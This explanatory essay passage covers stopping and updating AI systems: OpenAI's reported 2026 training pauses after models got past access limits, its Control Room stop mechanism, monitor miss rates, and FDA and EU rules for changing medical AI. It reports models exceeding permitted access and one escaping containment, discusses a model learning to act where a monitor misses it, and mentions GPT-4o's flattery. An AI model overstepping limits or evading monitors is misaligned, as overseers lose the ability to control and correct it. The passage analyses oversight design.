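### Objections to the game

Critics have focused on how the game represents human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the person make mistakes, mostly when little is at stake, and find that a robot which is fairly sure of its goal then has less reason to wait. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restated the problem as a game of incomplete information, in which one player lacks facts that another has. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) calls that version more rigorous but artificial, because its irrational person tries to get the worst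 outcome. People who press the wrong button are normally tired, rushed or misinformed. The 2025 paper instead uses a signalling game, in which one player's move reveals something about what that player knows. It also finds that a robot too certain of the goal has less incentive to defer to a person it considers irrational.

The basic game also leaves out the downside of waiting. If each question lowers the payoff by 1, a robot that is 90% sure gets 7.8 by asking and 8.0 by acting. Waymo made much the same trade-off when it reduced its cars' requests for confirmation after the blackout. But people at Waymo made that decision and can reverse it, whereas the robot in the game decides for itself when to stop asking.

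A more basic objection is that nobody knows how to give a real system this goal. The robot in the game aims to satisfy the person's preferences and is uncertain what they are. A model trained on accepted edits or five-star ratings has a reward that stands in for people's wishes, and nothing in that training makes it treat the reward as possibly wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would probably accept this, since they offer the game as a deliberately simple argument for designing systems that are uncertain about their objectives.

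### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI interrupted work on its strongest models several times in 2026, after models in internal use and testing got past limits on what they could access. Its response relies much less on the models' incentives than either theory does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out the company's safeguards from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, quotes the company as saying that researchers can't yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. OpenAI therefore keeps models in training cut off from the internet and monitors everything they do.

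OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first of the two training pauses on August 18. The company had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run remained on hold. It also set a rule that staff are expected to pause a job if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious breach is false. This puts the burden of proof on continuing, which is sensible when wrongly continuing could do much more harm than losing some computing time to an unnecessary pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

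The second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1 and covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. It followed a failed automatic shutdown. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The shutdown then failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours, five times the limit OpenAI had announced a month earlier, before someone stopped it by hand.

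### Stopping output within 35 seconds

In November, OpenAI described a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. In *Control Room*, OpenAI promises to halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and either raises an alert or orders a stop. A stop order marks the job's ID as terminated. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request.

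The 35-second delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions that the software checks to save time. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem. At that scale, 35 seconds amounts to about 97 hours of combined agent work.

Timing also starts only when a person or system gives the order to stop. The August targets allow 30 minutes for an alert to arrive and another 30 for staff to judge it, so a stop could come an hour after the monitoring first detects trouble and still meet every target. A monitor that orders the stop itself would avoid most of that delay, but it would also raise more false alarms.

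The stop doesn't depend on the model's cooperation or on researchers building a stop function into their own programs. The verified monitor that hands control of a vehicle to a backup is similar in this respect. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all requests until the service is back. Failing closed like this suits research, where an outage mainly wastes time and money. 凤凰网 reports that the system covers all research jobs with frontier models, and that OpenAI has separate ways to withdraw its public models.

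Even with an external switch, halts can affect what the model learns, which is the problem Orseau and Armstrong described. If trainers score a halted job as a failure, a policy-gradient method makes the actions that led to the halt less likely. The model may learn to behave better, or it may learn to do the same thing in a way the monitor misses. If trainers discard the job, they risk the bias that comes from deleting interrupted episodes.

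### What a stop leaves behind

Stopping a model's output does not change its weights, so any unwanted behavior it has learned remains after the halt. So do the files it has written, the messages it has sent and the programs it has started elsewhere. To restore a trusted state, staff have to find what the model changed and return each item to a known-good version.

In September, OpenAI chose the most thorough remedy for the weights. TechSpot reports that the company would not resume training the model and planned a fresh run with improved alignment. Starting over avoids having to decide which checkpoint was the last good one, which was a problem in the GPT-4o rollback, but it discards everything the model had learned. Few companies could afford to do this often. A fresh run may also develop the same habit if the tasks and rewards that produced it remain, which is presumably why OpenAI planned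 to improve the alignment training too.

After the July incident, OpenAI also had to repair the computer systems around the model. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced standing access rights and strengthened the isolation of jobs that run model-written code. It had a limited, more secure way to run code fairly soon, but in mid-August a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to the new environment.

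### Deciding when to resume

The delay in stopping the job accounted for two and a half hours, or about 1%, of the 11-day pause in September. Stopping a job faster limits the damage a model can do but barely shortens the pause. Most of the time goes into finding the cause, repairing it and gathering evidence that the repair works.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier pause, in which staff withdrew internal access to a model built to work alone for long periods. They turned its failures into new tests, trained it to remember instructions better over long sessions, and built a monitor that evaluates whole sequences of actions. Then they replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and staff judged the missed actions to be of low severity,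 so they restored limited access.

Replaying real failures is a good test of whether a particular repair works. It is weaker evidence that the next failure will be caught, because the model may do something new. A small set of replays also leaves the monitor's miss rate uncertain. If a monitor catches every bad action in 20 independent replays, it could still be missing up to about 14% of such actions, at 95% confidence. OpenAI adds that a replayed model doesn't always attempt the same thing again.

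In August the company cleared its jobs one by one, which let safe work restart early and gave priority to moving safety research. In September it required staff to validate the fixes and attack the new barriers before work resumed. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company added blocks in two independent layers. The September incident came about a month after the August announcement, so the evidence for resuming had not been strong enough to rule out another breach. However, the improved monitoring detected the incident within minutes, which is better than relying on the barriers alone.

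OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and accepts that AI developers can't yet match the rigour of those industries, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

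A related review controls wider use of a model, which starts in isolated research, then moves to OpenAI's staff and finally to the public. 日本時事新聞 explains that the model and its safeguards must both pass a safety review before each move, and that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. The move to staff use is a large step because it gives the model access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. The review would catch a model like the April 2025 version of GPT-4o only if someone tests for the right fault and the reviewers act on a bad result.

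OpenAI makes these decisions itself, supervised by a safety committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Outside testers examine its most capable models before public release, but staff may have halted and restarted training more than once by then.

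## Medical devices: approving a plan for change in advance

A company that wants to sell diagnostic AI in the United States usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whereas OpenAI decides for itself when a model is safe enough to release. The FDA judges the product as it stands when the company applies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the rules rest on the assumption that a device will stay largely the same while people use it. A maker generally has to apply again before changing a device significantly.

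By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them for radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most makers had used a route for moderate-risk products, in which they show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Because a new application takes time and money, makers generally lock their models after approval.

A locked model can lose accuracy as patients and medical practice change. The FDA's database of adverse events is a poor way to detect this. *AEGIS* cites a review of 943 reports on 823 AI devices, which found that a gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as an adverse event. A locked model can therefore get worse for years without its maker having to report anything.

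The FDA's remedy is the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in its original application and explains how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022.

### What a plan contains

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), replaced its 2024 guidance of the same name. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker who departs from an authorised plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can have the product seized.

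One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that monitors a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Its maker expects to collect more data and wants to use it to reduce false alarms.

The plan begins with a description of modifications. Here the maker would promise fewer false alarms and a sensitivity (the share of unstable patients the alarm catches) no more than a stated margin below the original device's. The maker also states how often it will update the software and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA wants a short list of specific, testable changes.

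The next part of the plan is a modification protocol, which covers collecting data, retraining, testing and release. The maker has to set the pass marks in advance and keep the test patients' data away from its developers. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If a version fails, the maker records the failure and doesn't release that version.

As an exception, the maker may repeat a test if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This makes sense when the cause is a damaged data file, but each repeat gives a bad version another chance to pass. A version with a 5% chance of passing each test by luck has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests.

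The last part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others. One of these risks is that an update will work less well for some groups of patients.

Rollback gets less attention. The FDA's list of questions for makers to consider includes whether they will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version, "if applicable". Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, advise companies to include rollback criteria in the protocol. This is good advice, because OpenAI and Cloudflare relied heavily on a stored version when their updates went wrong.

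Under this scheme, the FDA approves the method for updating a device once, and the maker then approves each update itself. The maker runs the tests, judges the results and keeps the records. The FDA doesn't intend to re-examine updates made according to the plan, even if the maker later applies for some other change. This saves both sides a lot of work, but patients depend on how well the maker follows its own procedures.

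### Changes that need a new application

An update has to stay within the device's intended use. Suppose the retrained alarm can predict instability before it begins, which the old version couldn't do. The maker can't add a claim of prediction under the plan, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The maker has to apply again, even though the discovery might help patients.

Another of the FDA's examples is a program that analyses photographs of skin lesions for doctors. Under its plan, the maker can extend the program to new smartphones if their cameras meet a stated minimum. The maker can't add a heat-sensing camera or release a version for patients to use by themselves.

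A change on the list can also fall outside the plan if the maker departs from the protocol. In a third example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to use a different standard for deciding which answers are correct from the one in the protocol. The company probably needs to submit a new application, as do most companies that want to change the plan itself.

### Updates without a person

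The guidance covers both changes that people make and changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA also calls "continuous learning". A plan can allow updates once a year or continuously, and versions that adapt to one hospital or one patient. The guidance is more permissive than the proposed European aviation rules, which would ban learning in operation.

The FDA is cautious about automatic updates, though. It says only that it will consider them, taking into account the device's risks and the agency's experience with such plans. It suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" on what the software may change, and discuss their plans with the agency before applying. In all six of its worked examples, the manufacturer makes and tests the changes.

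Frequent updates also make a test less reliable if it reuses the same patients. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent developers from learning about the test patients through repeated use. A system that updates automatically every night would test on them 365 times a year and gradually select for whatever makes a model pass.

### Few devices have a plan

Patryk Dabek and colleagues counted the plans in a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* in May 2026. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the team identified 794 AI devices that the FDA had authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan.

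Dabek and colleagues call this a possible "missed opportunity" and say the barriers have not been identified. Timing may explain part of it, because the FDA finalised its guidance only in December 2024, near the end of the second of those three years. Some makers may also plan no changes that would need a new application. For others, writing a detailed plan for an update they may never make could be more trouble than applying later.

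The researchers also checked how much of each plan was public:

| Part of the plan | Share of plans reporting it |
|---|---|
| List of changes | 90% |
| Protocol for making and testing them | 83% |
| How the maker will notify users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

The FDA recommends all four elements, so one that isn't public may still be in the confidential application. But hospitals can't read that application, and in more than a quarter of cases a hospital would be buying a device without a complete public account of how it may change.

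Among devices with a notification plan, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, and 33% showed a notice in the software. More than half used at least two methods. Doctors are probably more likely to miss revised instructions than a notice in the software, because few reread the manual for software they already use.

### Fibresolve: an update made under a plan

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs and is hard to distinguish from more than 200 related diseases. To be sure of the diagnosis, doctors sometimes have to remove a piece of lung, an operation that can kill the patient. Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, helps by estimating from a chest scan whether a patient has the disease. The FDA authorised it in 2024, together with a change plan.

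*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2 of Imvaria's software, which combines the original neural network with a new one that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung capacity is missing, the software uses version 1 alone, so Imvaria keeps a version known to work in service as a fallback. Version 1 handled 29 of the 300 patients in the test.

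Both versions assessed the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. Version 1 identified 34 of them (41.0%) and version 2 identified 37 (44.6%). Of the 217 patients without the disease, version 1 correctly cleared 188 and version 2 cleared 191. The versions gave different results for only 10 patients, and these totals imply that version 2 was correct for eight of them. On the thinner, more detailed scans for which Fibresolve is intended, both versions identified a larger share of patients with the disease (55.0% for version 1 and 57.5% for version 2).

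For version 2 to pass, the results had to show that it was at most 10 percentage points worse than version 1. It passed easily, since the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. But the margin is generous for such a small test. With similar uncertainty, a version that found four fewer patients than version 1 would probably have passed too.

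This is good evidence that a plan can deliver a modest, careful improvement, even though some of the researchers work for Imvaria. It isn't evidence about learning from use, because Imvaria trained the new network on the same group of patients as version 1, not on data from hospitals using Fibresolve. The test patients were those from the study that had supported the original authorisation, and their records dated from 2005 to 2018, so the result can't show how well either version works on today's patients. Both versions also found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still fairly normal.

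For version 2, version 1 was both the original and the previous version, so one comparison covered both. From version 3 onwards, the original and the previous version are different, and a company that compares a new version with only one of them can miss a gradual decline in performance.

### AEGIS: turning a plan into rules

A plan has to specify how large a loss is acceptable and what happens when an update exceeds it. The FDA leaves those numbers to the maker. *AEGIS*, a scheme that checks each update of a sepsis model on a fixed set of patients, shows what a full set of rules could look like.

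In its main test, researchers retrained the model repeatedly, and the software made one of four decisions about each version:

- Reject: sensitivity is below 0.65, or another safety measure is below its minimum.
- Clinical review: sensitivity is below 0.66, or more than 0.015 below a fixed reference. People have to decide.
- Conditional approval: between 30% and 70% of the monitored inputs, such as temperature or blood pressure, have changed noticeably. Operators can release the version but have to watch it more closely.
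- Approve: the version passes all these checks.

The reference was 0.723, the sensitivity of the first version. A separate alarm goes off if the version already in use does badly on the newest batch of patients, or if more than 90% of the inputs have changed.

| Step | New data | Sensitivity | Inputs changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First version | 0.723 | 0% | Approve |
| 1–5 | More patients from the same hospital | 0.742–0.753 | 0% | Approve |
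| 6 | Patients from another hospital | 0.809 | 41% | Conditional approval |
| 7 | Clean new batch, but contaminated training data | 0.702 | 0% | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 0.697 | 100% | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Clean data | 0.824 | 3% | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | 100% | Reject, with alarm |

At step 7, sensitivity was 0.021 below the reference, more than the tolerance allows. It was still above both minimums, so without the reference the software would have approved the version.

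The reviewers would have had to weigh the extra missed cases against fewer false alarms. Specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom the model correctly does not flag, had risen from 0.933 to 0.950. On a hypothetical ward with 100 sepsis patients and 900 others, the new version would miss about two more cases and raise about 15 fewer false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the software can't determine.

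The decision was also close. When the researchers repeated the calculation on random resamples of the test patients, they got the same decision only 59% of the time.

### When the alarm goes off

"Approve, with alarm" means that a new version is ready and the version in use has a problem. The researchers treat the alarm as a reason to release the new version sooner. This can be right, for example if a hospital has changed its equipment and only the new version has learned to read the results.

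Step 8 doesn't support the idea well, however. Its sensitivity was even further below the reference than at step 7, yet it needed no review. The researchers explain that the full system defers the comparison with the reference in this case, and that a simpler set of rules would have sent the version to clinicians. The approval was based on the fixed set of patients, so it doesn't show that the new version could handle the extreme records any better. On those fixed patients, the last fully approved version had caught more cases, with a sensitivity of 0.753. Dropping a check after an alarm is a bad idea because people are then under pressure to replace the model quickly.

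"Reject, with alarm" is the most serious result, because the version in use is failing and no new version is acceptable. The researchers say this calls for more than a standard rollback. If the incoming records are corrupt, an older model may fail on them too, and the hospital would then have to switch the system off and rely on its staff.

When the model failed at step 10, it flagged so few patients that it missed more than half of the sepsis cases. But its ranking score, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, had barely fallen, from 0.922 for the first version to 0.912. This version would probably have passed under a plan that set a pass mark only for the ranking score.

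Rejecting the version also left the corrupted records in the training data, because the software in this test added every batch whatever it decided about the model. After step 10, corrupted records made up 25,000 of the 48,994 in the training set, so the next version would have learned from them too. To recover, staff would have to restore the data as well as the model.

The researchers chose the test's thresholds for illustration, and a real maker would have to justify its own with a study of the risks. They also created most of the faults to trigger particular decisions, so the test shows that the rules work as written, but not that they would catch a fault nobody had planned. They did not measure how much work the reviews would create for clinicians.

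They did test the detection of changed inputs on real differences between two hospitals. The software never reached the 30% threshold with batches of 100 patients or fewer. It reached it 11% of the time with 200 patients and every time with 500. A small hospital might need months to collect that many. The software raised no false alarms in 100 batches of each size from the original hospital, though the true false-alarm rate for any one size could still be about 3%.

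The software measures only changes in the inputs, so it can't detect concept drift directly. AEGIS could detect it only when the version in use began to do worse on new patients whose diagnoses doctors had confirmed.

### Why the reference must stay fixed

Suppose a maker compares each update only with the version before it and allows a loss of 0.015. If every update loses 0.014, each one passes:

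| Update | Sensitivity | Loss since previous version | Loss since original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.723 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.709 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.695 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.681 | 0.014 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.014 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 0.653 | 0.014 | 0.070 |

The second update goes to review because sensitivity has fallen 0.028 below the fixed reference, more than the 0.015 allowed. Without that reference, no update would go to review until the fifth, when sensitivity falls below the review threshold of 0.66. By then the model misses 70 more cases per 1,000 than the original did, compared with 28 more at the second update. If the review threshold were also removed, the decline could continue indefinitely.

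This nearly happened in AEGIS's other test, on a model that outlines brain tumours in scans. The researchers compared each version with the last one released and allowed no drop in performance. The version at step 7 scored 0.742 for how well its outlines matched the correct ones. The next five scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698, and the software rejected them all.

The researchers then calculated what a more tolerant rule would have done. If the rule permits a loss of more than about 0.019, the version at step 8 passes and becomes the new reference. Each later version is then close enough to the one before it to pass, so all five pass, even though the last is 0.044 worse than the version at step 7. With the reference fixed at 0.742 and a tolerance of 0.02, only the first of the five would have passed.

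A fixed reference, however, doesn't protect later gains. The first sepsis version was the worst of the first six, so a model that had improved to 0.753 could fall back to 0.708 without a review. Comparing each version with both the original and the one before it, as the FDA recommends, would catch such a fall if it happened in one update.

The maker could instead let the reference rise but never fall. A lucky or lopsided result would then set a standard that later versions couldn't meet. At step 6, for example, sensitivity jumped to 0.809 partly because the model flagged more people, and its specificity fell to 0.881.

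The set of test patients also becomes outdated. The maker can replace it and still compare new versions with the original if it keeps the original and runs it on the new patients too, rather than relying on its old score. Imvaria's test, in which both versions assessed the same people, is a model for this.

US law applies the same principle between products. A company that wants to show its device is equivalent to a competitor's has to compare it with the version the FDA authorised, without any changes made later under the competitor's plan. A changed version can be used for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a new application.

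### European law

The EU's AI Act similarly exempts some planned changes from reassessment. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the maker didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's main requirements or alters the system's purpose. Such a change requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning doesn't count as substantial if the maker determined it in advance and recorded it in the technical documentation.

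Article 15(4) addresses feedback loops more directly than the FDA's guidance does. It requires makers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the data the system later receives. A sepsis alarm could easily create such a loop. Suppose it flags 100 patients who are about to develop sepsis, and early treatment prevents 40 of the cases. The records then show 40 patients who were flagged but never became ill. If the maker retrains the model on these records, it learns to classify such patients as safe and stops flagging them. Testing it on a fixed set of patients from before the alarm was introduced would help to expose the decline in accuracy.

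Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires makers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, add that makers have to provide for logs, which in medicine should record the model's version and each time a clinician overrode it. Investigators can then work out which version a doctor was using when something went wrong.

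Most of this doesn't yet bind the makers of medical devices. The definition in Article 3 has applied since February 2025 but imposes no duties by itself. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It delays the high-risk requirements, including Articles 14 and 15, until August 2028, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026). Article 43(4) will matter little before then, because the assessment it refers to checks those requirements. The European Commission also has until August 2, 2027 to set out where it will relax the AI Act's duties because device law already gives equal protection. Until it does, makers can't be sure what they will have to do.

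For now, device makers in the EU must follow the Medical Device Regulation, which has no equivalent of the American plan. A significant change can require a new assessment, and Freyer and colleagues write that the cost often leads makers to sell a static model. Even after 2028, a change could be exempt under the AI Act and still need a new assessment under device law.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform that would add predetermined change control plans to the device rules. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating it in late August 2026. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, welcome the plans but doubt that they go far enough.

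### Changes nobody foresaw

Critics mainly object that a maker can get advance approval only for changes it can anticipate when it applies. They argue that makers of innovative devices often can't do this. They also think American experience suggests that a plan is only as flexible as the regulator allows. A model that keeps learning from new data in an open-ended way doesn't fit the scheme at all.

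The FDA's own example of the alarm that learned to predict instability supports them. The maker had followed its plan and the model had become more useful, but the maker still had to file a new application before releasing the improvement. A pandemic would be a harder case, because a new disease could change what the alarm's inputs meant. The maker might then need to add a new kind of measurement within weeks, and a plan written years earlier would probably not list it.

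However, a plan doesn't have to predict what a model will learn. It can specify how the maker will retrain the model, how it will test the result and how much performance may change. This allows a good deal of learning within the device's original purpose. The maker does have to foresee which measures matter. OpenAI had tests and pass marks in April 2025, but none for flattery. A harmful update would pass just as easily under a medical plan with the wrong tests, and the maker could release it without asking anyone. The restriction to specific, testable changes is annoying for makers, but it gives the regulator something to assess.

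A medical device's behavior can change even when its maker alters nothing. Freyer and colleagues mention medical agents that search databases such as PubMed, a large index of research papers. A newly published study can change such an agent's advice. Khan and Saeed describe a similar problem with devices built on another company's general-purpose model. If that company retrains its model, the device may behave differently even if the hospital does nothing.

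Khan and Saeed recommend that buyers use their contracts to require documentation of the underlying model. That would help a device maker learn what it is building on, but it wouldn't stop the model from changing. To prevent that, the maker would need a contract that lets it keep using the version it tested and requires the supplier to give notice before withdrawing it.
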